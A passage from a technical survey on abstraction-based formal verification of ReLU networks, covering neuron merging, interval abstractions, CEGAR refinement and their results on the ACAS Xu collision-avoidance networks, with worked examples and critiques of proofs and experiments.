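Start with the edges that leave a group. Let the n neurons in the group have the values v₁, …, vₙ, with average v̄, and let their weights to some neuron in the next layer be w₁, …, wₙ. Together they contribute w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ. If no value is negative, replacing every weight with the smallest one cannot increase this sum, and replacing every weight with the largest cannot decrease it. Since the values add up to n·v̄,

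n · w_min · v̄ ≤ w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ ≤ n · w_max · v̄

Some weight between n·w_min and n·w_max, multiplied by v̄, therefore gives exactly the same contribution.

Suppose p is 3 and q is 1, so their average is 2. With no biases or other inputs, r receives 7 × 3 + 10 × 1 = 31 and s receives 8 × 3 + 11 × 1 = 35. A merged neuron with the value 2 can send 31 with the weight 15.5 or 35 with the weight 17.5, and both weights lie in [14, 22].

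Since r and s also merge, their replacement has to output 33, the average of 31 and 35, which it does with the weight 16.5. In general, mixing the weights and biases of two neurons can produce any weighted sum between theirs. The ReLU is continuous, so the merged neuron can output any value between the smallest and largest outputs in its group, including the average. For instance, if two neurons receive −4 and 6, they output 0 and 6. The merged neuron can output the average, 3, because it can receive a sum of 3.

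Repeating this argument layer by layer proves the theorem, but the argument works only for nonnegative values. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state the averaging proposition for all real numbers, and in that form it is false. For example, the values 2 and −1 have an average of 0.5, and with weights 1 and −1 they contribute 3. The merged edge would therefore need a weight of 6, which is outside [−2, 2].

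The theorem still holds because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, so every value in a hidden layer meets the condition. The network's inputs can be negative, but they are not merged. For a group of one neuron, the average is that neuron's own value, and the original weight reproduces its contribution.

### Negative inputs in the MILP encoding

To compute the output range of the abstract network, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal adapt the MILP encoding of the ReLU. With an interval weight, the solver would have to choose both the weight and the value it multiplies, and a product of two unknowns is not linear. They avoid treating the weight as an unknown by using only the ends of its interval. They replace s with the weighted sum that uses the lower weights and bias in the constraint z ≥ s, and the upper weights and bias in z ≤ s + M·t.

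This also relies on nonnegative values. If x is negative, the lower weight gives the *larger* product, so the two constraints can contradict each other. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x + 5) + ReLU(2x + 5)

Both neurons are always active, so y = 3x + 10, and the output range is [7, 13]. Merging the two neurons gives a single neuron z with the incoming weight [1, 2], the bias 5 and the outgoing weight 2. In the active case, the encoding requires

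x + 5 ≤ z ≤ 2x + 5

At x = −1, z would have to be at least 4 and at most 3. The inactive case has no solution either, because it sets z to 0. The solver therefore finds no solution for any negative x and reports the range [10, 14]. This range excludes the true minimum of 7, so the analysis would "prove" the false property y ≥ 10.

The abstract network is sound here, since it can output 7 at x = −1 by using the weight 1.5, so the error comes only from the encoding. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal give a proof that the encoding matches the network exactly, but one step assumes that the values from the previous layer are not negative. For the first hidden layer, these values are the network's inputs, which can be negative.

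Shifting the inputs before merging fixes the encoding. Substituting x = x′ − 1 gives an input x′ between 0 and 2. The two neurons become ReLU(x′ + 4) and ReLU(2x′ + 3), which compute the same values as before. The merged neuron now has the weight [1, 2] and the bias [3, 4], and the solver returns the range [6, 16], which contains [7, 13] but is wider. The same shift works for any input with a known lower bound. Another solution is to leave the first hidden layer unmerged, because its edges then carry single numbers instead of intervals.

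Gaps like these are easy to miss in a proof on paper, which is one reason to have a program check each abstraction. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example of a formal proof for one abstract network. The abstraction deletes three hidden neurons and adds an interval to the next layer's biases that covers everything those neurons could contribute. The proof shows, in small steps, that every output of the original network is also an output of the abstract one.

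### Contributions that no longer cancel

Merging is exact on the outgoing side when all the neurons in a group have the same outgoing weights. Otherwise, the merged edge can contribute anything from w_min to w_max times the sum of the group's values. For p and q above, whose values add up to 4, the range is 28 to 44, while the true contributions are 31 and 35.

Merging loses the most precision when the weights have opposite signs. Suppose two neurons always have the same value and feed an output through the weights +1 and −1. Their contributions cancel, so the output is always 0. Merging them gives a single edge with the interval weight [−2, 2]. If both neurons have the value 10, the abstract output can be anything from −20 to 20.

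Incoming weights cause the same problem. In the running example, y = ReLU(b) + ReLU(a − b), the input b raises the first neuron and lowers the second. If the two neurons merge, the new one has incoming weights [0, 1] from a and [−1, 1] from b, and an outgoing weight of 2. At a = b = 1, both incoming weights can be 1, so the merged neuron can output 2 and the network can output 4. The true maximum is 1. Merging is not worthwhile on this network, because it saves only one binary variable and gives a looser bound than interval arithmetic, which gives 2 without a solver.

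Such errors grow from layer to layer, since each merged neuron passes its widened set of values to the next layer. The loss of precision depends heavily on which neurons are merged. Elboher and colleagues, whose method the next section covers, reduce this loss by merging only neurons whose weights have the same sign and which push the output in the same direction.

### The experiment on ACAS Xu

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tested their method on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and reported detailed results for one of them. They built abstract networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 nodes. These counts must be per hidden layer, because neurons merge only within a layer and there are six hidden layers. The smallest abstract network has 12 hidden neurons instead of 300, and the largest has 192. For each size, they drew 30 random groupings of neurons and computed the output range with Gurobi.

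Gurobi took up most of the running time, and its time rose sharply once the abstract networks passed a certain size. When Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal gave it the full network, it did not return an answer, so they got a bound from the abstraction but not from this encoding of the original network. Reluplex, another exact method, had already proved the clear-of-conflict property on most networks of this size, although checking one threshold is a narrower task than finding a range.

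The upper bound fell as the number of nodes increased, mostly in the first few steps. It also depended on the grouping. With two nodes per layer, the highest upper bound among the 30 groupings was about twice the lowest. All these bounds are valid for the same network, so a user could run several random groupings and keep the lowest.

The experiment does not show how much of each bound, even the lowest, is error, because Gurobi did not find the true range. Running the concrete network on many inputs would have put a limit on the error. For example, if some input produced an output of 90 and the abstract bound was 100, the error could be at most 10. Sherlock's local search finds such inputs without any MILP.

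The lower bounds are even less informative because they were all 0. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal define their networks with a ReLU on the outputs as well, so no output can be negative. An ordinary output layer has no activation, so a score could go below 0. This matters for ACAS Xu because it chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

The upper bounds are also in some doubt. The ACAS Xu inputs include angles, which can be negative, and Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal do not report which input region they used or whether they shifted it. If they did not shift it, the encoding may have excluded some inputs.

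Their method has no refinement loop, so if the bound is too loose to prove a property, the user has to pick a new grouping and start again. Splitting a group would be a natural refinement, and it never widens the abstract network's output range. The averaging argument, weighting each part of the group by its size, shows that the coarser network can reproduce every output of the finer one. Once every neuron is in its own group, the abstract network is the original. A random grouping into four is not generally a split of a random grouping into two, so the grouping into two can give a tighter bound.

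### Other activation functions and other sets of weights

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020), in *Abstract Neural Networks*, worked out which activation functions permit this kind of merging. They show that it is sound if the activation function meets two conditions:

- Its outputs are never negative.
- For any list of inputs, some number between the smallest and the largest of them produces the average of their outputs.

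The averaging argument uses both conditions. The first makes a group's contribution fit the merged edge, and the second allows a merged neuron to output its group's average. Every continuous function meets the second, because it takes all the values between any two of its outputs. The logistic function meets both, so the method is not limited to ReLU networks, although the MILP encoding is.

The leaky ReLU, a common variant that multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to 0, violates the first condition. Sotoudeh and Thakur use the constant 0.5 and a network with one input x, two hidden neurons with incoming weights 1 and −1, and three outputs: the sum of the hidden values, the first hidden value and the second. For x = 1, the hidden values are 1 and −0.5, so the outputs are 0.5, 1 and −0.5. Merging the hidden neurons gives the outgoing weights [2, 2], [0, 2]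 and [0, 2]. None of these can be negative, so each output of the abstract network is zero or has the same sign as the merged neuron's value. The abstract network therefore cannot produce the true outputs, which include both 1 and −0.5.

With an ordinary ReLU, the merged version of the same network can produce the correct outputs. The original hidden values are 1 and 0, and the outputs are 1, 1 and 0. If the merged neuron's incoming weight is 0.5, it outputs 0.5, and outgoing weights of 2, 2 and 0 then give the same three outputs.

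Sotoudeh and Thakur prove more generally that, for every activation function with both positive and negative outputs, some network has an interval abstraction that misses a true output. The same holds for every function that violates the averaging condition, such as one that jumps from 0 to 1 and never takes the value ½.

They handle negative outputs with a shift, much like the one for negative inputs. If the activation function never goes below −0.5 on the inputs of interest, they add 0.5 to its output and subtract the effect in the next layer. In the leaky ReLU example, the shifted hidden values for x = 1 are 1.5 and 0, which average 0.75. The merged network can now produce the three true outputs as 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, 2 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 1 and 0 × 0.75 − 0.5 = −0.5.

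Sotoudeh and Thakur also replace the intervals with more general sets of weights. In an interval network, each weight varies independently. In the example above, the weights to the second and third outputs both range over [0, 2], so both can be 2 at once. But in the original network, the second and third outputs always add up to the first, so the two weights should add up to 2. An octagon, which can limit the sum or difference of any two weights, can express this relation and exclude the impossible combinations. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that merging remains sound with octagons and with general polytopes, but they leave open how much these abstractions would speed up verification in practice.

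They also leave open how to choose the groups, which were random in the ACAS Xu experiments. *DeepAbstract* (2020) proposes running the network on some inputs and grouping the neurons that behave similarly. A later section covers this approach.

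## Merging neurons and splitting them again on collision-avoidance networks (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2020)

An interval neural network needs its own solver encoding, because verifiers for ordinary networks expect one number on each edge. Elboher and colleagues restrict which neurons may merge, and in return every edge of the merged network keeps a single number as its weight. The result is an ordinary ReLU network N̄ with

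N̄(x) ≥ N(x) for every allowed input x

If N̄ never exceeds c, then N never does either. Any verifier for ReLU networks can check N̄ without being modified. N̄ bounds N only from above, so for a lower bound, one flips the signs of the output weights and builds an abstract network for −N.

### From several outputs to one

The method requires a network with one output y and a query of the form y > c. The ACAS Xu property that limits the clear-of-conflict score to 1,500 already has this form, but most properties of these networks compare scores with each other.

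One property to check is that the network always advises clear of conflict when the other aircraft is far away. The network's advice is the action with the lowest score, so the property fails if any of the other four scores, y₂ to y₅, is lower than the score for clear of conflict, y₁. As in the earlier "or" example, one adds a neuron tₖ = ReLU(y₁ − yₖ) for each of the other four scores. The sum of these neurons is positive exactly when the property fails, so the query becomes t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅ > 0. The network then no longer needs separate neurons for the five scores. Each score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so y₁ − yₖ is too, and tₖ can take its input directly from that layer.

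An "and" takes slightly more work. Two differences p and q are both positive exactly when the smaller one is, and three ReLUs compute the smaller one:

min(p, q) = ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p) − ReLU(p − q)

For p = 3 and q = −2, this gives 3 − 0 − 5 = −2. Nesting such pieces expresses any combination of "and" and "or". According to Elboher and colleagues, the number of added neurons is typically negligible compared with the size of the network.

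### Preparing the network

To keep N̄ above N, one has to know whether increasing a given neuron's value raises or lowers the output. For most neurons, this depends on the input. Suppose a neuron v feeds three neurons p, q and r with weights 2, −1 and 3, and the output rises with p but falls with q and r. Increasing v raises p and lowers q, which both raise the output, but it also raises r, which lowers the output.

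Elboher and colleagues solve this by copying neurons. They use four labels:

- A neuron is *pos* if none of its outgoing weights is negative, and *neg* if none is positive.
- A neuron is *inc* if raising its value, with the rest of its layer unchanged, never lowers the output. It is *dec* if lowering its value never lowers the output.

(The published definition of inc requires the output to rise strictly. That is too strong, because an inactive ReLU further on can block the change, and the method doesn't need it.)

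The output neuron is inc by definition. From there the procedure works backwards, and the sign of each edge and the label of the neuron it leads to determine which copy keeps the edge:

| Weight of the edge | Leads to an inc neuron | Leads to a dec neuron |
|---|---|---|
| positive | pos, inc copy | pos, dec copy |
| negative | neg, dec copy | neg, inc copy |

The neuron v above needs three copies. The pos, inc copy keeps the edge to p, the neg, inc copy keeps the edge to q, and the pos, dec copy keeps the edge to r. All three have the same incoming weights and value as v, so p, q and r receive the same inputs as before. The prepared network therefore computes the same function as the original.

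The table has four combinations, so a neuron needs at most four copies. A neuron with a single outgoing edge needs no extra copies. Elboher and colleagues put the size of an ACAS Xu network after preparation at 1,200 hidden neurons, up from 300.

### The merge rule and why the output can only grow

Two neurons may merge if they belong to the same hidden layer and have the same two labels. The weights of the merged neuron follow a simple rule:

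- **Incoming edges.** For each neuron in the previous layer, take the larger of the two weights if the merging neurons are inc, and the smaller if they are dec.
- **Outgoing edges.** For each neuron in the next layer, add the two weights.

The paper omits the proof that N̄ ≥ N for lack of space, but one can give it in two steps. The first step keeps both neurons and changes only their incoming weights. If the neurons are inc, both get the larger of their two weights on every edge. When the values arriving on those edges are not negative, this cannot lower either weighted sum, and since ReLU is non-decreasing, neither neuron's value can fall. Because both neurons are inc, the output cannot fall either. If the neurons are dec, both get the smaller weight, which cannot raise their values and so again cannot lower the output.

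After this step the two neurons have identical incoming weights and always have the same value. Replacing them with one neuron whose outgoing weights are the sums of theirs therefore doesn't change the network's output. All the error in a merge comes from taking the maximum or minimum.

Further merges are safe for the same reason, since the labels stay valid. An inc neuron has no negative weights to inc neurons and no positive weights to dec neurons, and taking maxima or minima within those groups can't change this. Merging can therefore continue until each hidden layer has at most four neurons, one for each combination of labels.

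The proof never uses the pos and neg labels. In the example, one inc copy of v could keep the edges to both p and q, so two copies of each neuron would be enough. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022, discussed in a later section) merges neurons by the inc and dec labels alone. Its rule also handles biases, which Elboher and colleagues assume to be 0. A bias acts like the weight of an edge from a neuron that always outputs 1, so the maximum or minimum applies to it as well.

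The proof requires non-negative incoming values, so negative network inputs are a problem in the first hidden layer, as they were for the interval encoding. Elboher and colleagues mention this condition in the caption of an example whose inputs come from other ReLUs. They don't describe shifting the inputs or exempting the first hidden layer. If their tool merged that layer without such a precaution, some of its ACAS Xu proofs may be invalid.

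The labels prevent one of the losses that random grouping causes. Two neurons that feed the output through the weights +1 and −1 never merge, because the first is inc and the second is dec. But two copies of the same neuron, which start with equal values, can still stop cancelling if one merges into an inc group and the other into a dec group, because merging can only raise the first value and lower the second.

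In the running example, y = ReLU(b) + ReLU(a − b), both hidden neurons are pos and inc, so they can be merged. The merged neuron takes the larger incoming weight from each input, which is 1 for both a and b, and its outgoing weight is the sum, 2. The abstract network is therefore 2 · ReLU(a + b), and its maximum is 4, the same poor bound as the interval merge gave.

### Three neurons, merged and split

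Elboher and colleagues illustrate the rule on a network with two inputs and three hidden neurons, all pos and inc:

y = 5 · ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 3 · ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4 · ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂)

The three neurons are v₁, v₂ and v₃. If v₁ and v₂ merge, the merged neuron's incoming weights are max(1, 4) = 4 and max(−2, −1) = −1, and its outgoing weight is 5 + 3 = 8. The table lists every possible merge. With both inputs between 0 and 1, each of these networks has its largest output at (1, 0), because every neuron's weighted sum increases with x₁ and decreases with x₂.

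| Neurons merged | Resulting network | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| none | the original | 25 |
| v₁ and v₃ | 9 · ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) + 3 · ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) | 30 |
| v₂ and v₃ | 5 · ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 7 · ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) | 33 |
| v₁ and v₂ | 8 · ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4 · ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) | 40 |
| all three | 12 · ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) | 48 |

For each pair of neurons, Elboher and colleagues take the largest difference between corresponding incoming weights, and they merge the pair for which it is smallest. The differences for v₁ and v₂ are 3 and 1, so the largest is 3. The largest difference is 2 for v₂ and v₃ and 1 for v₁ and v₃, so v₁ and v₃ merge first. The table shows that this is the least harmful merge in this example.

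The choice ignores outgoing weights, so it can favor a pair whose merger raises the output more than another would. If the outgoing weight of v₁ were 50 instead of 5, merging v₁ with v₃ would add 50 to the output at (1, 0), while merging v₂ with v₃ would add only 8. The rule would still pick v₁ and v₃. Instead of comparing weights, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* groups neurons whose values have similar bounds on the inputs being checked.

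Suppose all three neurons are merged and the property is y ≤ 35. The verifier returns the input (1, 0), where the abstract output is 48. The concrete network outputs 25 there, so the counterexample is spurious and refinement has to split one neuron from the group.

Elboher and colleagues give each original neuron a score with two factors. The factors are the largest difference between its incoming weights and those of the merged neuron, and the difference between the two neurons' values on the counterexample. At (1, 0), the original neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has 4.

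| Neuron | Largest weight difference | Difference in value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| v₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v₃ | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The neuron with the highest score, v₁, splits off, and v₂ and v₃ stay merged. The output at (1, 0) drops from 48 to 33, which is also the new network's maximum. The next call to the verifier therefore proves the property.

Splitting off v₂ would have lowered the output further, to 30, even though v₂ has a score of 0. The merged neuron has exactly the incoming weights of v₂, so the merge introduces no error for v₂ itself, but it applies those large weights to the other two neurons as well. The score measures how much the merge distorts a neuron and leaves out that neuron's effect on the rest of its group. For the property y ≤ 31, splitting off v₂ would have been enough, while splitting off v₁ leaves a maximum of 33 and requires another round. Any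 choice is sound, and a poor one only makes the analysis take longer.

An earlier version of the paper compared two other scores. One used the weight difference alone. The other multiplied that difference by the merged neuron's value on the counterexample, and it led to far fewer timeouts. The counterexample is useful because splitting an inc neuron that outputs 0 on it cannot lower the network's output for that input. But a merged dec neuron may output 0 while the original neuron's value is large, and splitting it could then help a lot. The published score handles this case because it uses the difference between the two values.

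### The loop and why it ends

The complete procedure is the CEGAR loop described earlier. It prepares the network, merges neurons to get N̄, and calls the verifier on N̄. After each spurious counterexample, it splits the highest-scoring neuron from its group and calls the verifier again.

The loop terminates provided the verifier finishes every call. The abstract network divides the prepared neurons into groups. Each refinement splits one group in two, and the loop never merges groups after the start, so the number of groups rises by one per round and cannot exceed the number of prepared neurons. If it reaches that number, every merge has been undone and N̄ has the same outputs as N. Any counterexample to N̄ is then also a counterexample to N, so the loop stops. Elboher and colleagues also allow incomplete verifiers, which may be faster but may make the loop incomplete too.

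For an ACAS Xu network, full merging leaves at most 24 hidden neurons, four in each of six layers. If preparation created 1,200 hidden neurons, the refinement loop could need 1,176 splits. The final network would then be four times as large as the original, so verifying the original directly would have been better.

Ideally, a split also never loosens the bound. Elboher and colleagues derive this from the merge rule, because one merge turns the finer network back into the coarser one and merging can only raise the output. This argument depends on the order of merges in neighbouring layers. Suppose a₁ feeds b₁ with weight 1 and a₂ feeds b₂ with weight 1, the other two edges between them have weight 0, and all four neurons are inc. Merging a₁ with a₂ first gives edges of weight 1 to both b₁ and b₂, and merging b₁ with b₂ then leaves one edge of weight 1. If b₁ and b₂ are merged first, the final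 edge has weight 2.

Both results are valid over-approximations. But if a tool used the weight 1 and later split a₁ from a₂, each would have an edge of weight 1 to the merged b neuron, whose value could double. The refined network would then be less precise than the one before it. Computing the weights as if the later layer had merged first avoids the problem. The proof of termination holds either way, because it depends only on the number of groups.

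### Two ways to start

The loop leaves open how many neurons to merge at the start. The simplest choice is to merge as many as possible, which Elboher and colleagues call abstraction to saturation. The abstract network is then tiny but may need many splits.

Their alternative merges one pair of neurons at a time, always the pair with the most similar incoming weights. After each merge, it runs the abstract network on the same set of allowed inputs, for example random ones. It stops merging as soon as one of these inputs violates the property, because the network has become too coarse.

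The published procedure keeps the merge that caused the violation, so the first call to the verifier cannot produce a proof, since at least one test input already exceeds the threshold. Undoing that last merge could save rounds. In the three-neuron example with the property y ≤ 35 and the test input (1, 0), the output rises from 25 to 30 after the first merge and to 48 after the second. Undoing the second merge gives a network with a maximum output of 30, so the first call proves the property.

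Elboher and colleagues expected stopping early to be faster, but on the ACAS Xu networks merging as far as possible almost always took less time. They attribute this to very coarse networks producing easy queries, so that many quick rounds take less time than a few slow ones. In the earlier version of the paper, they had already found that stopping early generally needs fewer rounds but is sometimes slower overall.

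The paper's main result on network size also comes from this comparison. In the runs that started from full merging and finished within 20 hours, the final abstract network had 268.8 nodes on average, 13% fewer than the original network's 310 (including five inputs and five outputs).

### Marabou with and without merging

Elboher and colleagues used Marabou, a complete verifier built around the Reluplex algorithm. They compared Marabou alone with Marabou inside their loop, which started from a fully merged network. The first test had 90 queries (two properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks), with a limit of 20 hours per query.

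The second test concerned robustness, meaning that a small change to an input should not change the advisory. For each of the 45 networks, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz took 20 inputs on which the best advisory had a much lower score than the runner-up, and checked whether changing each input value by at most 0.1 could make the runner-up's score as low as the best advisory's. This compares only two scores, so their difference can serve as the output y. The time limit was again 20 hours.

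| | Marabou alone | Marabou with merging |
|---|---|---|
| 90 property queries: solved | 35 | 58 |
| Median time where both succeeded (s) | 63,671 | 1,045 |
| Average size of the last network (nodes) | 310 | 385 |
| 900 robustness queries: solved | 893 | 805 |
| Median time where both succeeded (s) | 15.07 | 0.026 |
| Average size of the last network (nodes) | 310 | 104.4 |

Merging solved 23 more property queries and cut the median time from almost 18 hours to about 17 minutes.

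The robustness results are mixed. On the 805 queries that both the loop and Marabou alone solved, the loop cut the median time by a factor of several hundred, though Marabou's median was already only 15 seconds. The loop failed on 88 other queries that Marabou solved. Running both at once and taking the first answer would solve the same 893 queries as Marabou alone, many of them almost immediately.

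The final networks in the robustness test were probably small because Elboher and colleagues picked inputs with a large gap between the best two scores. A coarse over-approximation is enough for such inputs, as it was for the wider ranges of the robot arm. Inputs near the boundary between two advisories would presumably need many more splits.

Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, reran the 2020 tool on 900 robustness queries and 180 queries about safety properties, with a two-hour limit. It timed out on 116 of the robustness queries and nine of the safety queries. It therefore solved 784 robustness queries in two hours, compared with 805 in 20 hours in the original test. If the two sets are comparable, the tool solved only 21 more queries with ten times as much time, which suggests that the loop either succeeds early or gets stuck.

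### What a 13% reduction shows

Elboher and colleagues call the reduction from 310 nodes to 268.8 highly beneficial because verification becomes exponentially harder as networks grow. But their comparison with Marabou gives reason to doubt that size explains the gain in speed. On the 90 property queries, the final networks averaged 385 nodes, 24% more than the original, yet the median time was about 60 times shorter.

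The average of 268.8 also leaves out every run that hit the time limit. Those runs may well have ended with the largest networks, since each failed round adds a neuron. The average is also a poor guide to any one query, because the final networks averaged 104.4 nodes for the robustness queries and 385 for the property queries, on the same 45 original networks.

The loop starts from the prepared network, which has 1,200 hidden neurons, not from the original. A final network of 268.8 nodes is more than three quarters smaller than the prepared one, but most of those 1,200 neurons are copies that the method created. Much of the merging therefore only offsets the neurons added during preparation.

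Elboher and colleagues suggest that the larger networks were easier to verify because many of the original neurons were still merged. The copies may be another reason. Two copies of a neuron that have not merged with anything have identical incoming weights, so they are active on the same inputs. They increase the node count without adding new combinations of active and inactive neurons for a solver to rule out. It is unclear whether Marabou benefits from this. A run on the prepared network before any merging would have helped to separate the two effects, but the paper does not report one.

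The 13% is therefore weak evidence that ACAS Xu networks contain many superfluous neurons. The solved counts and running times are much better evidence for the method, at least on properties with enough margin. Both could still be improved, because after each split Marabou starts from scratch on a network almost the same as the last one.

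## Later versions of merging and splitting

The 2020 tool restarts Marabou after every split, often produces merged networks that are too coarse to prove anything, and uses a crude rule to choose merges. Researchers published a remedy for each problem in 2022.

### Reusing what the solver has ruled out

In *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, Elboher and colleagues reuse conclusions from one search in the next. A solver like Marabou explores a tree whose branches fix some neurons as active or inactive. If a branch for the merged network contains no violation, the solver can often skip part of the tree for the refined network.

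Suppose v is a merged inc neuron (raising its value never lowers the output), and the solver finds no violation with v active. If refinement then splits v into v₁ and v₂, both must be inactive in any violation on the refined network. To see why, suppose an input violates the property on the refined network with v₁ active. The merged network's output is at least as large, so the same input violates the property on that network too. On each incoming edge, v has the larger of the weights of v₁ and v₂, and the arriving values are not negative, so v is also active. This contradicts the solver's result. The same argument applies to v₂.

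Elboher and colleagues draw the weaker conclusion that v₁ and v₂ cannot *both* be active. If the solver makes v₁ active, it sets v₂ to inactive without a case split. This is sound, but it leaves three of the four combinations to search, although the argument rules out all but one.

The opposite finding, that no violation exists with the merged neuron v inactive, does not carry over to the refined network, which may still have a violation with the original neurons v₁ and v₂ both inactive. For example, v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) and v₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁) merge into v = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). At x₁ = x₂ = 1, v₁ and v₂ are both inactive but v is active. For dec neurons, the roles of active and inactive are swapped.

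A branch usually fixes neurons in several layers. Splitting v doesn't change the layers before it, but in later layers it can only lower the values of inc neurons and raise those of dec neurons. An inc neuron that is active after the split was therefore active before it, and a dec neuron that is inactive after the split was inactive before it. A stored conclusion remains valid if the branch fixes later inc neurons only as active and later dec neurons only as inactive. The published rule is stricter. It lets the solver use a stored conclusion only when the solver has set *every* later inc neuron to active and every later dec neuron to inactive. This condition is necessary only for the neurons that the branch fixes, so the rule probably rejects some valid conclusions. Splits must also undo merges in reverse order, since otherwise a split can raise the output.

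The method requires changes inside the solver, whereas the 2020 scheme works with any unmodified verifier. Elboher and colleagues built it into Marabou and ran 1,080 queries on the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of two hours each. It solved 978, compared with 955 for the 2020 tool. It was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119, counting differences of up to five seconds as ties. It visited an average of 5.6 states in the search tree, compared with 7.2 for the 2020 tool, so there was little work to save. Bookkeeping took 82 of the average 885 seconds.

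The 2020 tool was the only baseline. The new version solved 805 of the 900 robustness queries in two hours. Marabou alone had solved 893 in the 2020 test, though with 20 hours per query, so the tool may still perform worse than Marabou alone, even with reuse.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea without merging. It considers a series of queries on one network, such as a search for the largest perturbation that leaves a classification unchanged. If a new query allows only some of the earlier inputs and forbids no additional outputs, every combination of active and inactive neurons that the solver has ruled out stays ruled out. No condition on layers is necessary because the neurons are the same in every query. Reusing the ruled-out combinations made Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast.

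*MUC-G4* (2025) describes a method for incrementally verifying compressed networks. The method reduces each contradiction to a minimal set of constraints and skips every remaining branch that contains this set.

### Raising the threshold with the output

Merging can raise the output so much that every allowed input becomes a counterexample. Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, try to compensate by raising the threshold as well. They call their method CEGARETTE, and illustrate it on a network with one input x between 20 and 21:

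y = 3 · ReLU(10x) + 4 · ReLU(x)

The output lies between 680 and 714, so the property y ≤ 800 holds. Merging the two neurons gives 7 · ReLU(10x), whose output lies between 1,400 and 1,470, so every allowed input becomes a spurious counterexample. The 2020 tool would have to split the neurons again.

The merged network's output is never below 1,400 and the original network's output is never above 714, so merging adds at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 on every input. If the merged output stays below 800 + 686 = 1,486, the original output stays below 800. The merged output never exceeds 1,470, which proves the property without refinement.

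In general, CEGARETTE computes a lower bound l on the merged network's output and an upper bound u on the original's. If l is greater than u, it raises the threshold c by l − u. After each split, it recomputes the bounds and the threshold. Once the original network is restored, l cannot exceed u, so the threshold returns to c and the loop terminates as before.

This construction can prove the property only when the merged network is unnecessary. The merged output is never below l, so it can stay within the raised threshold c + l − u only if l ≤ c + l − u, which means u ≤ c. In that case, the bound on the original network has already proved the property, as in the example, where 714 is below 800. If u is greater than c, every allowed input violates the raised threshold.

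The check with the raised threshold can even fail for a property that u is enough to prove. For y ≤ 750, the threshold is 750 + 686 = 1,436. The merged network exceeds this, so CEGARETTE refines, although 714 is below 750. It would be better to bound the difference between the two networks on the *same* input. That difference is 70x − 34x = 36x, which is at least 720, so the threshold would become 1,470 and the check would succeed.

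Cohen and colleagues compared CEGARETTE with the 2020 tool on robustness queries for the ACAS Xu networks and for three classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. Both tools used Marabou.

| Networks | Time limit | Solved by the 2020 tool | Solved by CEGARETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 2 hours | 397 | 851 |
| MNIST, 144 hidden neurons | 3 days | 396 | 576 |
| MNIST, 320 hidden neurons | 3 days | 230 | 718 |
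| MNIST, 224 hidden neurons | 3 days | 595 | 529 |

CEGARETTE solved 65% more queries in total than the 2020 tool, although it did worse on one MNIST network. Among the queries that both tools solved, CEGARETTE was faster on 764 and the 2020 tool on 677. On ACAS Xu, the 2020 tool was faster on 272 queries and CEGARETTE on 115.

Many of the extra proofs may come from the bounds on the original network. When Cohen and colleagues computed these bounds with interval arithmetic, CEGARETTE solved 397 ACAS Xu queries, the same number as the 2020 tool. It solved 851 with a tighter method that tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs. Interval bounds are probably too loose for l to exceed u, which leaves the threshold unchanged. The paper does not report how many queries the tighter method solves by itself on the original network, which would be a natural control.

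Cohen and colleagues also did not test Marabou without abstraction, reasoning that earlier work had shown abstraction often beats direct verification. However, abstraction did not beat direct verification in the 2020 robustness test.

The baseline's ACAS Xu score is also puzzling, because the same tool solved almost twice as many robustness queries in the residual-reasoning experiments with the same two-hour limit. Different perturbation sizes could explain this, since the tool's success depends heavily on them.

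### Freezing a neuron at its bound

Jiaxiang Liu and colleagues, in *Abstraction and Refinement*, add a second way to simplify a network. Their tool, NARv, can *freeze* a neuron by replacing it with a constant. The constant is the neuron's upper bound over the allowed inputs if the neuron is inc, and its lower bound if the neuron is dec. Either replacement never lowers the network's output, so the result is an over-approximation. NARv then folds the constant into the next layer's biases and removes the neuron.

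Take two inputs between 0 and 1 and the network

y = 2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + ReLU(4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2)

Both hidden neurons, v₁ and v₂, are inc. At (1, 1) their values are 1 and 3, so y = 5. Merging them gives 3 · ReLU(4x₁ − x₂ + 2), which outputs 15 there. Freezing v₁ at its upper bound of 2 instead gives 4 + ReLU(4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2), which outputs 7. The highest output over all allowed inputs is 10 for both the original and the frozen network, and 18 for the merged one.

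Merging is inaccurate when the incoming weights differ a lot. The error from freezing depends instead on how much the neuron's value varies, so freezing suits robustness queries with small perturbations, where most values vary little. Freezing every hidden neuron at its interval bound would reproduce interval arithmetic.

To choose the next step, NARv estimates each neuron's value V as the midpoint of its bounds and picks the neuron with the smallest V. It then compares the estimated loss of freezing that neuron with the loss of merging it with each possible partner:

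- The loss from freezing is the distance between V and the constant.
- For a merge, each of the two neurons contributes its V multiplied by the relative change in its incoming weights. This is the sum of the absolute changes divided by the sum of the absolute original weights.

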